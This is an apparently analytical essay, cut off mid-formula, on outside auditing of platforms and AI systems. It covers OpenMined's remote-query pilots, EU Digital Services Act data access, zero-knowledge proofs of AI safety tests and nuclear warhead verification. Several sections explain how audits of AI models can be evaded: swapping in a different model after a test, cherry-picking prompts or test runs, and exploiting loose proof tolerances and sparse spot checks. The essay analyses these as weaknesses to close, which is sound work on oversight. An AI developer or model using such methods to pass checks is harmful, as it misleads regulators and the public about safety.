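Rival experts can check a company's systems only if they can access its data, and some of the largest social media companies have been giving researchers less of it. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter, now X, withdrew free access for academic researchers in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later. In August 2026 Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers. Boutopoulou asks who outside the platforms will be able to tell whether such measures work.

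OpenMined, a non-profit, makes software that lets outsiders study a company's data without receiving a copy. Its founder, Andrew Trask, was the lead author of the structured transparency paper, and the software implements several of that paper's five components.

### Sending the program to the data

OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains the procedure using the example of a log of people's prompts to a language model and its replies. The company that owns the model sets up a server running OpenMined's software, PySyft, and loads both the real log and a mock version with the same size and columns but invented contents.

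A researcher who wants to know how often the model produces abusive replies downloads the mock log and writes a program that scores each reply. Once it works, she submits it to the company with a description of her project. An employee reads the code, runs it on the real log and looks at the result. If he approves, he puts the result on the server for her to download, so she gets her scores without reading anyone's conversations.

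The older methods are slower or more restrictive. At the US government's statistical research centres, a researcher with special clearance works on a secure computer on site, then leaves without her results while staff review her project. Other organizations build an interface that answers a fixed set of questions. *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, argues that a company can use such an interface to limit what auditors ask, and can refuse other questions by citing the cost of adding them. With PySyft, the researcher writes her own question in an ordinary programming language, so the company can no longer refuse on those grounds.

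The company can still refuse. The employee also sees the answer before the researcher does, so the company could release reassuring results and withhold embarrassing ones. The researcher would know that the company had turned her down, but might not know whether the reason was privacy or the answer itself.

OpenMined acknowledges that in its simplest setup, the researcher must also trust that the company has loaded the real log. More elaborate versions would make the data very difficult to fake or swap. The researcher would then have better reason to believe an answer, but the company could still decline to provide one.

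### Job adverts and suggestive videos

In March 2019 a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook. Governments and technology companies responded with the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online, including one to examine whether algorithms were leading users towards it. In September 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter launched the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes to develop and test OpenMined's tools. RNZ (2022), New Zealand's public broadcaster, asked whether the absence of the biggest platforms would weaken the effort.

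By the end of the first phase in November 2023, OpenMined had installed its software at two platforms, the French video site Dailymotion and Microsoft-owned LinkedIn, and four outside researchers had used it. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports that LinkedIn supplied about 70 million records, each showing the top post in a user's feed, and Dailymotion supplied 10 million records of recommended videos.

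The LinkedIn study examined which industries appeared in people's feeds and how the choice of algorithm affected the job adverts they saw. Technology, finance and law were two to three times as prominent as their share of American employment would suggest. Wagh and colleagues present this as evidence of subtle algorithmic bias, but it could also be that people in these industries use LinkedIn more than other workers do.

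At Dailymotion, the researchers used the company's own "suggestiveness score", which combines signs of sexual and violent content. The main algorithm, which handled 77 per cent of traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of scores, while two others recommended only those in the lower half. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the algorithms didn't disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. The researchers also found that the top 10 per cent of videos received 75 per cent of the main algorithm's recommendations. The equivalent figure for LinkedIn was 25 per cent.

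The researchers obtained real findings about working systems without seeing individual records, but these findings are only distantly related to the question that led to the Christchurch Call. Experts at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, had originally proposed a study of extremist content, according to GPAI's *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (2025). That doesn't show that either company vetoed such a study, and starting a trial with something easier is sensible. But the pilots never tested whether a company would approve a question whose answer could seriously damage it.

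Dailymotion's data governance team reviewed every query by hand. LinkedIn relied on differential privacy, and its own data managers set the budgets, according to OpenDP, which made the privacy software.

Setting the budget can limit an investigation as effectively as rejecting queries. A standard way of protecting a count adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε, if each person can change the count by at most one. If a researcher has to divide a total budget of ε equally among *k* counts, the average error in each becomes:

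*k*/ε

Suppose a company allows an auditor a total privacy budget of 1. If she asks for one count, it will be wrong by about 1 on average. If she asks for 50, each will be wrong by about 50. An error of 50 hardly matters in a count of a million posts, but it would ruin a study of how many of the 80 midwives in a town saw a particular advert. Whoever sets the budget therefore influences how many questions she can ask and how small a group she can study.

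Mock data can make this problem worse. LinkedIn's mock records were tidier than the real ones, which had many extreme values, so programs that worked on the mock data had problems with the real data. The researchers had to send repeated requests to find out what the real data looked like. Under a fixed total budget, each request would leave less of it for the questions they wanted to answer.

Beers and Toner say that keeping the data with Dailymotion avoided an extensive legal review and made the process much less onerous. Wagh and colleagues don't report how long the company took to approve queries. *OpenMined* counts it as a benefit that a company can review code "on their own time, at their own pace", but a researcher studying an election campaign might then receive her answer after the vote.

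Most of the evidence about the pilots also comes from people close to the software. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* names four people who wrote the technical report on the pilots, and all four list OpenMined as their affiliation in the paper by Wagh and colleagues.

### When both sides have a veto

Beers and Toner also describe a trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The two rehearsed a case where a government wants to test a secret model with secret questions, for instance about biological weapons. The institute didn't want the company to see the questions, and the company didn't want the institute to obtain the model. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions.

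They put both inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that supports remote attestation. Anthropic could read the institute's testing program but not the questions. Either side could refuse any computation, and the enclave produced certificates showing that it had run only what both sides had approved. After setup, the test took less than two hours.

The institute and the company each have a veto, which is much more valuable to the company because it already has the information the institute needs. The institute can refuse in order to protect its questions, but it learns nothing about the model if the company refuses.

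OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued* describes an alternative in which a quorum of the parties can approve a computation. For example, a company, a regulator and a university could each hold a share of the control, and any two could approve a computation. The regulator and the university could then approve one on the company's data even if the company objected. But the company would have to agree to this before loading the data, and few companies would do so unless a law required it.

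Hiding the researcher's program from the company would also weaken the veto, since an employee can't reject a question he can't read. OpenMined was developing this feature when Beers and Toner wrote. But the employee also couldn't check whether the program was designed to smuggle out trade secrets, so another reviewer or an automatic filter would have to.

Beers and Toner concede that in every deployment up to then, OpenMined's procedure had let the owner approve or deny all research questions, and that many owners might be less willing than those who had volunteered. They want legislation as a backstop. One example is the proposed US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, under which the National Science Foundation would vet research projects and social media companies would have to supply the information.

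### A regulator who can compel

The European Union already has a law of this kind. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. About 25 services qualify, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). The EU recently added ChatGPT, classing it as a search engine because the Act has no category for very large AI services.

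Researchers apply to the company for public data on a platform, such as posts, under Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). For non-public data, such as records of what the platform recommended to its users, they need a national regulator to make the request for them under Article 40(4). *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, sets out both procedures. Coimisiún na Meán decides most requests for non-public data because most of the large platforms have their European base in Ireland.

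The procedure for requesting non-public data became fully usable in October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules (a delegated act) came into force. A researcher applies through an online portal to the regulator in the platform's home country or in her own. If she applies in her own country, the regulator there makes an initial assessment and forwards the application. She must show that she belongs to a research institution, has no commercial interest in the work, can keep the data secure, and needs the data to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include illegal content and threats to elections, fundamental rights and children.

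The home regulator has 80 working days to decide. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a legally binding "reasoned request" and determines how the researcher will get access. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. Under Article 40, it can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that providing access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. The platform must also propose another way to meet the researcher's needs, and the regulator decides whether to accept. The Irish law firm Matheson notes that mediation may follow, that a platform can challenge the whole request on appeal, and that the regulator can later withdraw a researcher's access.

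A platform therefore has no legal right to refuse a question because it is embarrassing. On paper, this removes the veto that platforms kept in every OpenMined pilot.

The procedure started slowly. One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 on five of seven points, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). The regulator said, among other things, that the team hadn't given enough evidence of its independence from commercial interests or its ability to keep the data secure. Two of the team's members had taken part in an earlier pilot that discussed the procedure thoroughly, so less experienced applicants may find it harder.

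After the regulator issued guidance that month, Matheson said the regulator had not yet used its power to demand data. On 19 May, nearly seven months after the portal opened, the Commission and several national regulators met the platforms to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

### Refusing to share what was already public

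The main enforcement case concerns public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Act, partly because the company had obstructed researchers. X had approved only about 5 per cent of their requests, according to Netzpolitik's *Digital Services Act*. It rejected applicants who couldn't prove beyond doubt that they would use the data solely to study systemic risks. The Commission answered that researchers don't have to prove that the data could serve no other purpose. It also ruled that taking more than two months over an application was an unlawful delay, and that X couldn't use its terms of service to stop eligible researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) public pages.

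In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's revised plan to comply. X promised free access in generous volumes, faster decisions, and terms that allow eligible researchers to scrape (Samuel 2026, *X's Data Access Remedies*). An EU advisory board had called the plan insufficient (The Brussels Times, *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*). X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan, and an outside auditor will then assess the changes. X will still screen the applicants. Samuel cites a tracker to which researchers submit their correspondence with platforms, and none of the applicants to X recorded there had received direct access. He argues that the only way to test X's promises is to apply and see what happens.

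The case also shows that a refusal can have little to do with privacy. Marsh and Seiling (2026) point out in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that the access X refused researchers was equivalent to a package it sold to anyone for $5,000 or more a month. Better cryptography would therefore hardly have changed the company's answer.

### Whether the technology makes the right usable

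OpenMined's *Response to the NTIA on AI Accountability*, a summary of its advice to a US government agency, argues that auditors want answers rather than data. On this view, regulators could oversee companies more easily because they wouldn't have to arrange to transfer sensitive files.

This argument is stronger for non-public data under Article 40 than it was for X's public posts. If TikTok objected that handing over its recommendation records would expose trade secrets, the regulator could have the researcher's program run on TikTok's servers and send her only the result. TikTok would then lose most of its second legal ground for objecting. The same method could help applicants who can't show that their university would keep the data secure, although it wouldn't help them prove their independence.

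Mock data could also help researchers decide what to ask for. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, warns that researchers have to request specific data without knowing what platforms collect. A mock copy of a database would at least show them its columns. But if the company chose which databases to copy, it could leave out the most revealing one, so the regulator would need the power to order copies of more databases.

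Critics worry that companies can still shape the scrutiny a law requires. The Digital Services Act obliges large platforms to commission and pay for yearly independent audits. In the first round of audits of recommendation systems, the platforms and their auditors developed the main definitions and methods themselves. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that this led to significant inconsistencies, even between audits of the same requirement. AlgorithmWatch's *Diverse auditing ecosystem for algorithmic risks* calls for auditors, especially non-profits, to have funding that doesn't depend on demand from platforms.

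The record so far supports the critics more than OpenMined. OpenMined has shown that outsiders can get useful answers from data they never see, which is a considerable achievement, but only from companies that chose to cooperate. LinkedIn, which welcomed the four researchers in the pilot, didn't respond when a Brazilian group applied to its Article 40 programme, according to NetLab UFRJ's *LinkedIn*. One unanswered request proves little, but it illustrates how a company can cooperate on a planned project without being open to uninvited questions. X made its promises because of a fine, in a dispute that didn't depend on privacy technology.

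OpenMined's claim could still be right in a narrower form. A regulator that can compel access might use remote audits to answer questions a platform would rather not answer, without exposing its users' data. The first vetted requests would be a good chance to try this.

The regulator would then approve the questions. CELE's *Data Access for Researchers* argues that the EU's rules give national regulators wide discretion over which researchers qualify. This could matter most when the research concerns governments. Someone studying how often ministers press a platform to remove posts would need permission from one public authority to investigate others. A regulator's veto is still easier to challenge than a company's, because the regulator must decide by a deadline and use published criteria. The rejected TikTok team could tell other researchers which five points it had failed, whereas several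 applicants to X got only another round of questions.

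## Zero-knowledge proofs of compliance: what a developer can prove and still hide

An AI developer may have to answer a regulator's questions but still not want to give it access to the model's weights, because anyone who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The developer could instead provide a compliance proof, which is a cryptographic proof that a system satisfies a stated rule. The developer tests the model against the rule on its own computers, then gives the regulator the result and a proof that it ran the test correctly on the right model.

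### From a claim to a proof

Suppose a developer claims that its model refused at least 990 of 1,000 requests for help with dangerous experiments. It first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, so it can't swap in a more cautious model for the test. It then writes the test as a program that feeds each request to the model, grades each answer and counts the refusals. It runs the program and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced at least 990 refusals. The regulator checks the proof against the commitment without receiving the weights.

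Checking can be much quicker than redoing the test, because the verifier can use random numbers. Most of the work in running a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a prover claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each table has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Redoing this in the ordinary way takes 125 billion small multiplications. Instead, the verifier can pick a random column of numbers *r* and check that:

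*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

This takes only 75 million. If any entry in *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Modern proof systems use more elaborate random checks and apply them to committed numbers, so the verifier doesn't need to see the tables.

Developers already publish test results, but outsiders usually have to trust them. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how to attach proofs to such results. For a sample of real models, it proved that private weights achieved a stated accuracy or fairness score on public test data.

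*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) extended the idea to training. In its system, ZkAudit, the developer commits to both the training data and the weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then send a question written as a program, and the developer returns the answer with a proof. For example, a novelist could find out whether her book was in the data. The system reveals the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), and it doesn't protect against somebody deliberately corrupting the data before training.

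Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder than proving what the model answered, because training takes far longer and often involves randomness. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one system that can prove a developer obeyed a fairness constraint during training, but it works only for decision trees, which are far simpler than language models.

### What a proof costs

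In April, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still called these proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters (weights). In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered them, and rated the method as needing more research and development. Two systems described in November suggest that the computing requirements are much less prohibitive.

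In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) used a single graphics processor to prove what an open model with 32 billion parameters computed over 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words). The proof took 92.5 seconds and cost about 6.4 cents. At that rate, a test with 1,000 requests of that length would cost about $64 and take one processor about 26 hours. However, Sable isn't zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals something about the computation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model's weights, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

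Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it works on a version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. It handles about 111 tokens a second on one processor, so 1,000 passages of 1,024 tokens would take under three hours. But by default, each proof covers only the model's top choice for the next token after the passage. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard.

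This overhead is small for an audit but large for a service. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a computation as to perform it, so a company that proved every reply would need dozens of times its present computing power. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits and methods that need less computation for continuous monitoring.

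A proof may also describe a slightly different model from the one customers use. Sable and FlashProve work with whole numbers, but companies usually run their models on rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary from one run to the next. Both systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers first. When Solberg compared the two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model on ordinary text, the most likely next token differed nearly 14 per cent of the time. Converting two other models changed their scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic by less than two percentage points. If a company proves that the whole-number version passed a safety test and then serves the original, the proof doesn't show that the original would pass. The company could serve the whole-number version instead, but it would run more slowly with many users at once.

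A cheaper approach is to check only a sample of the computation. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each unit computes its value from the units in the layer before:

*a*ⱼ = φ(Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ)

Here *a*ⱼ is the unit's value, the *a*ᵢ are the values feeding into it, the *w*ᵢⱼ are weights and φ is a fixed function. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which the company commits to its weights in advance and, after each answer, to the value of every unit. The verifier picks a random unit in the last layer, asks for the numbers that feed into it and recalculates its value. The verifier then does the same for one of the units that fed into it, and continues back to the input. The company only has to reveal the numbers along this path, which cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds.

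The saving comes at the expense of both secrecy and certainty. The verifier sees some of the real weights, so the method isn't zero-knowledge. It works well against a company that secretly runs a substantially different model, since the numbers then disagree in many places. In tests on image classifiers and a language model with 7 billion parameters, Anchuri and colleagues never saw a substitution escape. But a company might alter only one unit in a layer of *N*, and a random path would then catch it with a probability of at most 1/*N*. If the layer has 10,000 units, the chance that *k* paths catch the change is at most:

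1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*k*

By checking a thousand paths, the verifier would have less than a 10 per cent chance of catching it, and reaching 95 per cent would take about 30,000. Anchuri and colleagues reply that a low chance can still deter cheating if the verifier sends many queries or the penalties are severe. That argument is persuasive when the concern is a company saving money by serving a cheaper model millions of times, but much less reassuring when the concern is one dangerous answer.

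*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes zero-knowledge spot checks on the original model rather than on a whole-number version of it. At the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation in every reply, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Reducing that tolerance to a tenth would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song discloses this, but a customer who saw only a "verified" badge would not know how much it allowed.

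All these methods also depend on unproven cryptographic assumptions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) questions whether it is prudent to rely on such assumptions to oversee AI, now that AI is helping to attack them. It cites recent results, still under review, that would weaken elliptic-curve cryptography. Sable and FlashProve rely instead on hash functions, which those results don't directly threaten.

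### When the test needs a human judge

The refusal test requires grading the answers. A program can look for phrases such as "I can't help with that", but it may take a biologist to recognize that a polite refusal gives away a dangerous detail. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) ask whether a proof can keep data secret when the check depends on an outside source, such as an expert's judgment or a laboratory experiment. They call this source an oracle. Both sides can get answers from it, but they can't reduce it to a program and run it themselves.

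One example is an AI system that uses an employee's medical records to assess whether she is fit to work at heights. Her employer needs to know that the conclusion is sound, and checking it takes a physician's judgment about the records, but she shouldn't have to give her employer those records. In another example, a company has used AI to design a drug and wants to convince a partner that the molecule works without revealing its structure. The partner could test a sample, but could also analyse it to discover the structure.

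They prove that no method can protect the secret in every case of this kind. Their argument is easiest to follow with the drug. Imagine a table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for each of *m* laboratory tests, where a zero means that the molecule passed. The company claims to know a molecule *w* that passes them all. If *f* stands for the laboratory, this means:

*f*(*w*, *i*) = 0 for every test *i* from 1 to *m*

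Suppose the results are as random as coin tosses and there are 2^*m* molecules. Each has a 1 in 2^*m* chance of passing every test, so the chance that no molecule passes them all is about 37 per cent. Even if one does, finding it without help would take an astronomical number of tests.

Now suppose that no molecule passes, but a cheat picks one at random and pretends that it does. She follows the honest company's procedure but uses invented results for that molecule, so her messages are the ones an honest company would send if those results were true. The verifier can question the laboratory, but the real and invented results differ only for the molecule she picked. He can expose her only by asking about it, and to do that he has to know which one it is. So any procedure that reliably catches cheats must also lead the verifier to an honest company's secret.

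The result holds even if the verifier can spend much longer on the check than the original computation took. It also holds under a weaker privacy requirement, where the verifier may learn part of the secret but can't work out all of it.

Adding a second AI system does not help either. In debate, a method that some AI safety researchers favour, two systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge. If both know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only one knows it, its opponent and the judge can pool what they learn, which puts them in the same position as the single verifier.

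The theorem rules out a method that works for every such check, but not methods that suit particular ones. Real laboratory results also aren't random coin tosses. The theorem doesn't affect tests that a computer can run from start to finish, such as those in ZkAudit.

Chiesa and colleagues also got round the problem by having the oracle sign its answers. The laboratory tests the molecule and digitally signs each result. The company then proves in zero knowledge that it holds a molecule and a full set of signed results showing that the molecule passed. The partner can verify the signatures through the proof without asking the laboratory about the molecule. Similarly, a biologist could read an AI model's answers and sign a verdict on each, and the developer could prove that at least 990 verdicts were "safe" without publishing any of the answers.

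The biologist would see everything she graded, and everyone else would have to trust her to give honest verdicts and guard her signing key. That makes her a trusted third party, so the recursive oversight problem returns. The proof lets thousands of people rely on her judgment without seeing the evidence, but it doesn't show whether the developer chose her because she was lenient. If the developer can also decide whose signatures count, it can hire several biologists and use the verdicts it likes best.

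### A thousand clean answers

Even an honest test with a flawless proof can fall well short of its goal. Suppose a developer proves that its model gave no dangerous answers to 1,000 hidden prompts, and that the prompts were a random sample of real use. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean test is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

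If a model has no failures in a test of 1,000 prompts, the test gives 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. But a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 300,000 dangerous answers in 100 million queries, so a model could satisfy a rule of "no failures in 1,000 prompts" and still do a great deal of harm.

A bigger test, with about three million clean answers, would lower the limit to one failure in a million. At Sable's speed and price, proving those answers would take 100 processors about a month and cost roughly $190,000, which a large developer could easily afford.

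But a random sample measures average use, and people who want dangerous help don't behave like average users. If a model fails 0.3 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone has a better than even chance of success after about 230 attempts. A skilled attacker would need fewer, because he would look for wording that works.

If the developer chose the prompts, the 0.3 per cent limit doesn't apply. The developer could try 10,000 prompts in private, discard the ones that went wrong and prove that the model passed 1,000 of the rest. It could also draw fair samples and publish only the best result. A model with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent passes a fair test about one time in 20, so a developer that ran 20 tests would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one clean result, for which it could publish a valid proof.

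Cryptography can prevent some cherry-picking of test prompts. The developer could commit to a log of all its users' prompts, and a public source of random numbers could then determine which ones went into the test. Time-stamped random numbers would also show when the developer drew each sample, and a rule could require it to report the first. Somebody would still have to make sure the log was complete, since the developer could leave out prompts from the customers who caused the most trouble.

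Alternatively, an outside evaluator can write the prompts and keep them secret, so that the developer can't train the model to pass. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a pilot that used a secure enclave for this. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had also used one in their rehearsal, but the pilot tested a real commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on part of a private set of safety prompts called AILuminate. Both sides still have to trust the chip, and because the public can't see the prompts, it has to trust that the evaluator asked hard enough questions.

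Proofs that live replies came from the audited weights would expose a company that swapped models after an audit. Anchuri and colleagues call this swap "fairwashing" when the audited model is fair and the deployed one is biased. But even without a swap, a system can pass an audit and behave differently elsewhere.

### A proof in place of disclosure

Critics of compliance proofs worry that a company could use a valid proof of a narrow claim to avoid giving a court, a journalist or a researcher the much wider access they had asked for. *Show Me You Comply* says that its approach "resolves the tension between audit transparency and asset confidentiality", because auditors get evidence without access to the model or the data. That is true when the auditor knows exactly what to ask. But a proof can only establish a claim that somebody has already specified, and journalists and lawyers often discover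 the important question by reading documents they requested for another reason.

American governments' use of algorithms gives some reason for this worry. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* cites a study of 157 uses of AI by federal agencies, which found that nearly half came from commercial vendors or partnerships with them. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records, but only those an agency controls. A vendor that licenses software to an agency often keeps control of the code, so people can't get the code through the Act. Some governments have promised vendors not to treat the vendors' tools as ordinary public records.

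If an agency does control the code, the vendor can argue that it is a trade secret, which the Act exempts. In 2019 the Supreme Court broadened the exemption for confidential business information. Vendors have also claimed trade secrecy against people who wanted to know how an algorithm worked to defend their right to due process. But requests sometimes succeed. Campaigners, for example, used the Act to obtain a computer model behind the Environmental Protection Agency's greenhouse gas policy.

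Vendors therefore already have legal grounds for refusing, but a refusal looks bad, and a proof could make it look responsible. Suppose a county uses a company's software to score defendants before bail hearings. One defendant suspects that her score is high because the software has confused her with somebody else, and she asks how it works. The company replies with a proof that its error rates for black and white defendants differ by less than two percentage points. The proof is valid and useful, but it doesn't answer her question. A busy judge might still accept it as evidence that the software is sound and deny her request.

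Joshua Kroll, who designed the tax-audit scheme that Garfinkel described, makes the opposing case with his colleagues in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They argue that disclosure is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding an algorithm to account. If a city that allocates school places by lottery publishes its program, parents can see that the program is fair, but not whether the city actually ran it or whether officials reran it until a child they favored got a place. If the city commits to the program and its random numbers in advance, then proves that they produced the published results, parents can check both without learning anything about other people's children.

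Proofs can also let the public check claims about rules and code that would stay secret anyway. A tax office can't publish its rule for choosing whom to audit, because cheats would learn how to avoid being chosen, and courts may never force a vendor to hand over its code. In such cases, refusing a proof wouldn't lead to disclosure, and the public would know less.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks publishing source code would solve the problem. But the Knight Institute objects that Kroll and colleagues' version of accountability leaves much to developers' discretion and does not address democratic oversight or public participation. For example, a city can prove that it followed its lottery rules, but parents may think places should go to the children who live nearest.

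Whether a proof opens up a secret or protects it depends heavily on who writes the test. In the bail case, the company chose to prove something about average error rates. Under a system like ZkAudit, the defendant's lawyer could write the test herself. She could ask what the score would have been without a conviction that belonged to somebody else, and receive an answer with a proof that it came from the software the county uses. She would learn more than most defendants could from the source code, which would remain secret. But this works only if the company is obliged to answer, much as Article 40 obliges large platforms to answer vetted researchers.

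The public also needs access to the exact statement the developer has proved. "Our model passed an independent safety test" could refer to any of the tests described above, including one in which the developer picked the prompts or one that let it skip nearly half of the computation. A useful statement would identify the model, who chose the prompts and how, who graded the answers, how many earlier tests the developer ran and how much error the proof allows. If the prompts must stay secret, an evaluator could commit to them, then publish them once they are no longer dangerous or useful.

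The remaining condition is that the proof adds to other kinds of access instead of replacing them. The defendant's lawyer is better off if she can use a proof and still ask a judge for the code, but she may be worse off than with no proof at all if the company can use it to defeat her request. Cryptographers can't settle this, but governments can when they buy software. The Knight Institute suggests making contracts conditional on vendors sharing data. A contract could also state that a valid proof is no reason to refuse a request for information. Legislators face a similar choice, as they have in California, when they decide whether certification should protect an AI developer from lawsuits.

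## Arms control: what happens after a violation is detected

A court can fine or shut down a company in its own country for breaking a safety rule, but no court has that power over a government that breaks a treaty. Arms control therefore shows how much a proof can achieve when nobody is clearly responsible for acting on it. Arms control has also inspired an unusual kind of zero-knowledge proof, which would let a government show that a physical object is a nuclear warhead without revealing its design.

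### Testing a warhead without seeing inside

American and Russian treaties have limited deployed strategic weapons, which inspectors can check by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers. If a treaty covered warheads in storage, inspectors would have to confirm that the object in a sealed container was a real warhead, because a government could otherwise dismantle fakes and keep the originals. But no government would let foreign inspectors see how its warheads work.

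Earlier proposals put an electronic device between the measurement and the inspector, so that she saw only whether the object had passed. According to Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*, the inspector could steal secret data from the device, and the owner could tamper with the device to make harmless objects look like warheads. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a test that never records the secret data.

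A machine fires neutrons at the container. Detectors behind the container hold tiny superheated drops, which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Some parts of the warhead block more neutrons than others, so the bubble counts would normally form a picture of its interior, like an X-ray. To prevent this, the owner privately preloads each detector with bubbles. If a detector would collect 1,000 bubbles with nothing in the way, the owner preloads 700 where a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 300, and 150 where it lets through enough to make 850. After the test, every detector holds about 1,000 bubbles, so the inspector sees no picture of the interior.

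The preloads must also vary at random, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston explained in an earlier paper, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. If the owner preloaded exactly 700 bubbles every time, only the 300 added by the measurement would vary, and an inspector who saw many tests could work out that secret number from the variance. If the preload also follows a Poisson distribution, the total has a variance of 1,000 whatever is in the container.

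A dishonest owner could preload the detectors to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, he must offer them in pairs, and the inspector chooses which of each pair to use on the object being inspected and which to use on a reference warhead she already trusts. If he has prepared one detector for the fake and one for the real warhead, he has a 50 per cent chance of the right match each time, so enough rounds will almost certainly expose him.

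A single detector reveals little about a fake. If the expected total is 1,000, the standard deviation is √1,000, or about 32. Suppose a fake leaves each of 100 detectors 50 bubbles short. That is a shortfall of only 1.6 standard deviations in each, which about six in every hundred detectors would show by chance with a genuine warhead. But the combined shortfall, measured in standard deviations, is:

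(100 × 50) / √(100 × 1,000) = 5,000 / 316 ≈ 16

Chance would practically never produce that. A cleverer fake might leave half the detectors 50 short and the other half 50 over, so the sum looked right. The inspector can catch this by squaring each detector's difference from 1,000 and averaging the squares. The average should be about 1,000 for a genuine warhead but about 3,500 for this fake. Glaser and colleagues simulated a test of this kind on an object whose tungsten rings they had replaced with lead. With 60 to 65 detectors, the test missed the substitution less than 1 per cent of the time when set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of genuine objects for retesting.

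Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method on metal cubes in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. They used seven detectors and expected a total of 1,191 bubbles. The matching object produced only random variation, and three of the four fakes stood out clearly. The fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, gave a result that a genuine object would produce about 1.3 per cent of the time, so an inspector would probably want to repeat the test.

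The secrecy depends on the test succeeding. A panel convened by Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, pointed out that if the neutron source failed to fire, the detectors would still hold the preloads, which amount to a negative of the design. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015), the panel also stressed that the test shows only that objects match. If the reference warhead were an empty container, other empty containers would pass. Taking the reference from a deployed missile would help, but inspectors would need to guard it continuously.

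Even when the test is perfect, the owner of a warhead that fails it can blame a misaligned beam and has a real security reason to refuse a closer look. The inspector's government must then decide what to do.

### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought negotiators were neglecting the question of how to respond to a detected violation. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if that government fears the consequences will outweigh its gains. He developed the argument in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) examines in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*.

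Iklé distinguished measures that restore the military balance from measures that leave the violator worse off. If the injured country merely restores the balance, the violator can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". A simple calculation shows why. Let *G* be what a government gains by cheating successfully, *d* the chance that others detect it, *r* the chance that they respond effectively once they know, and *L* the loss they then inflict beyond cancelling the gain. On average, cheating brings:

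(1 − *dr*)*G* − *drL*

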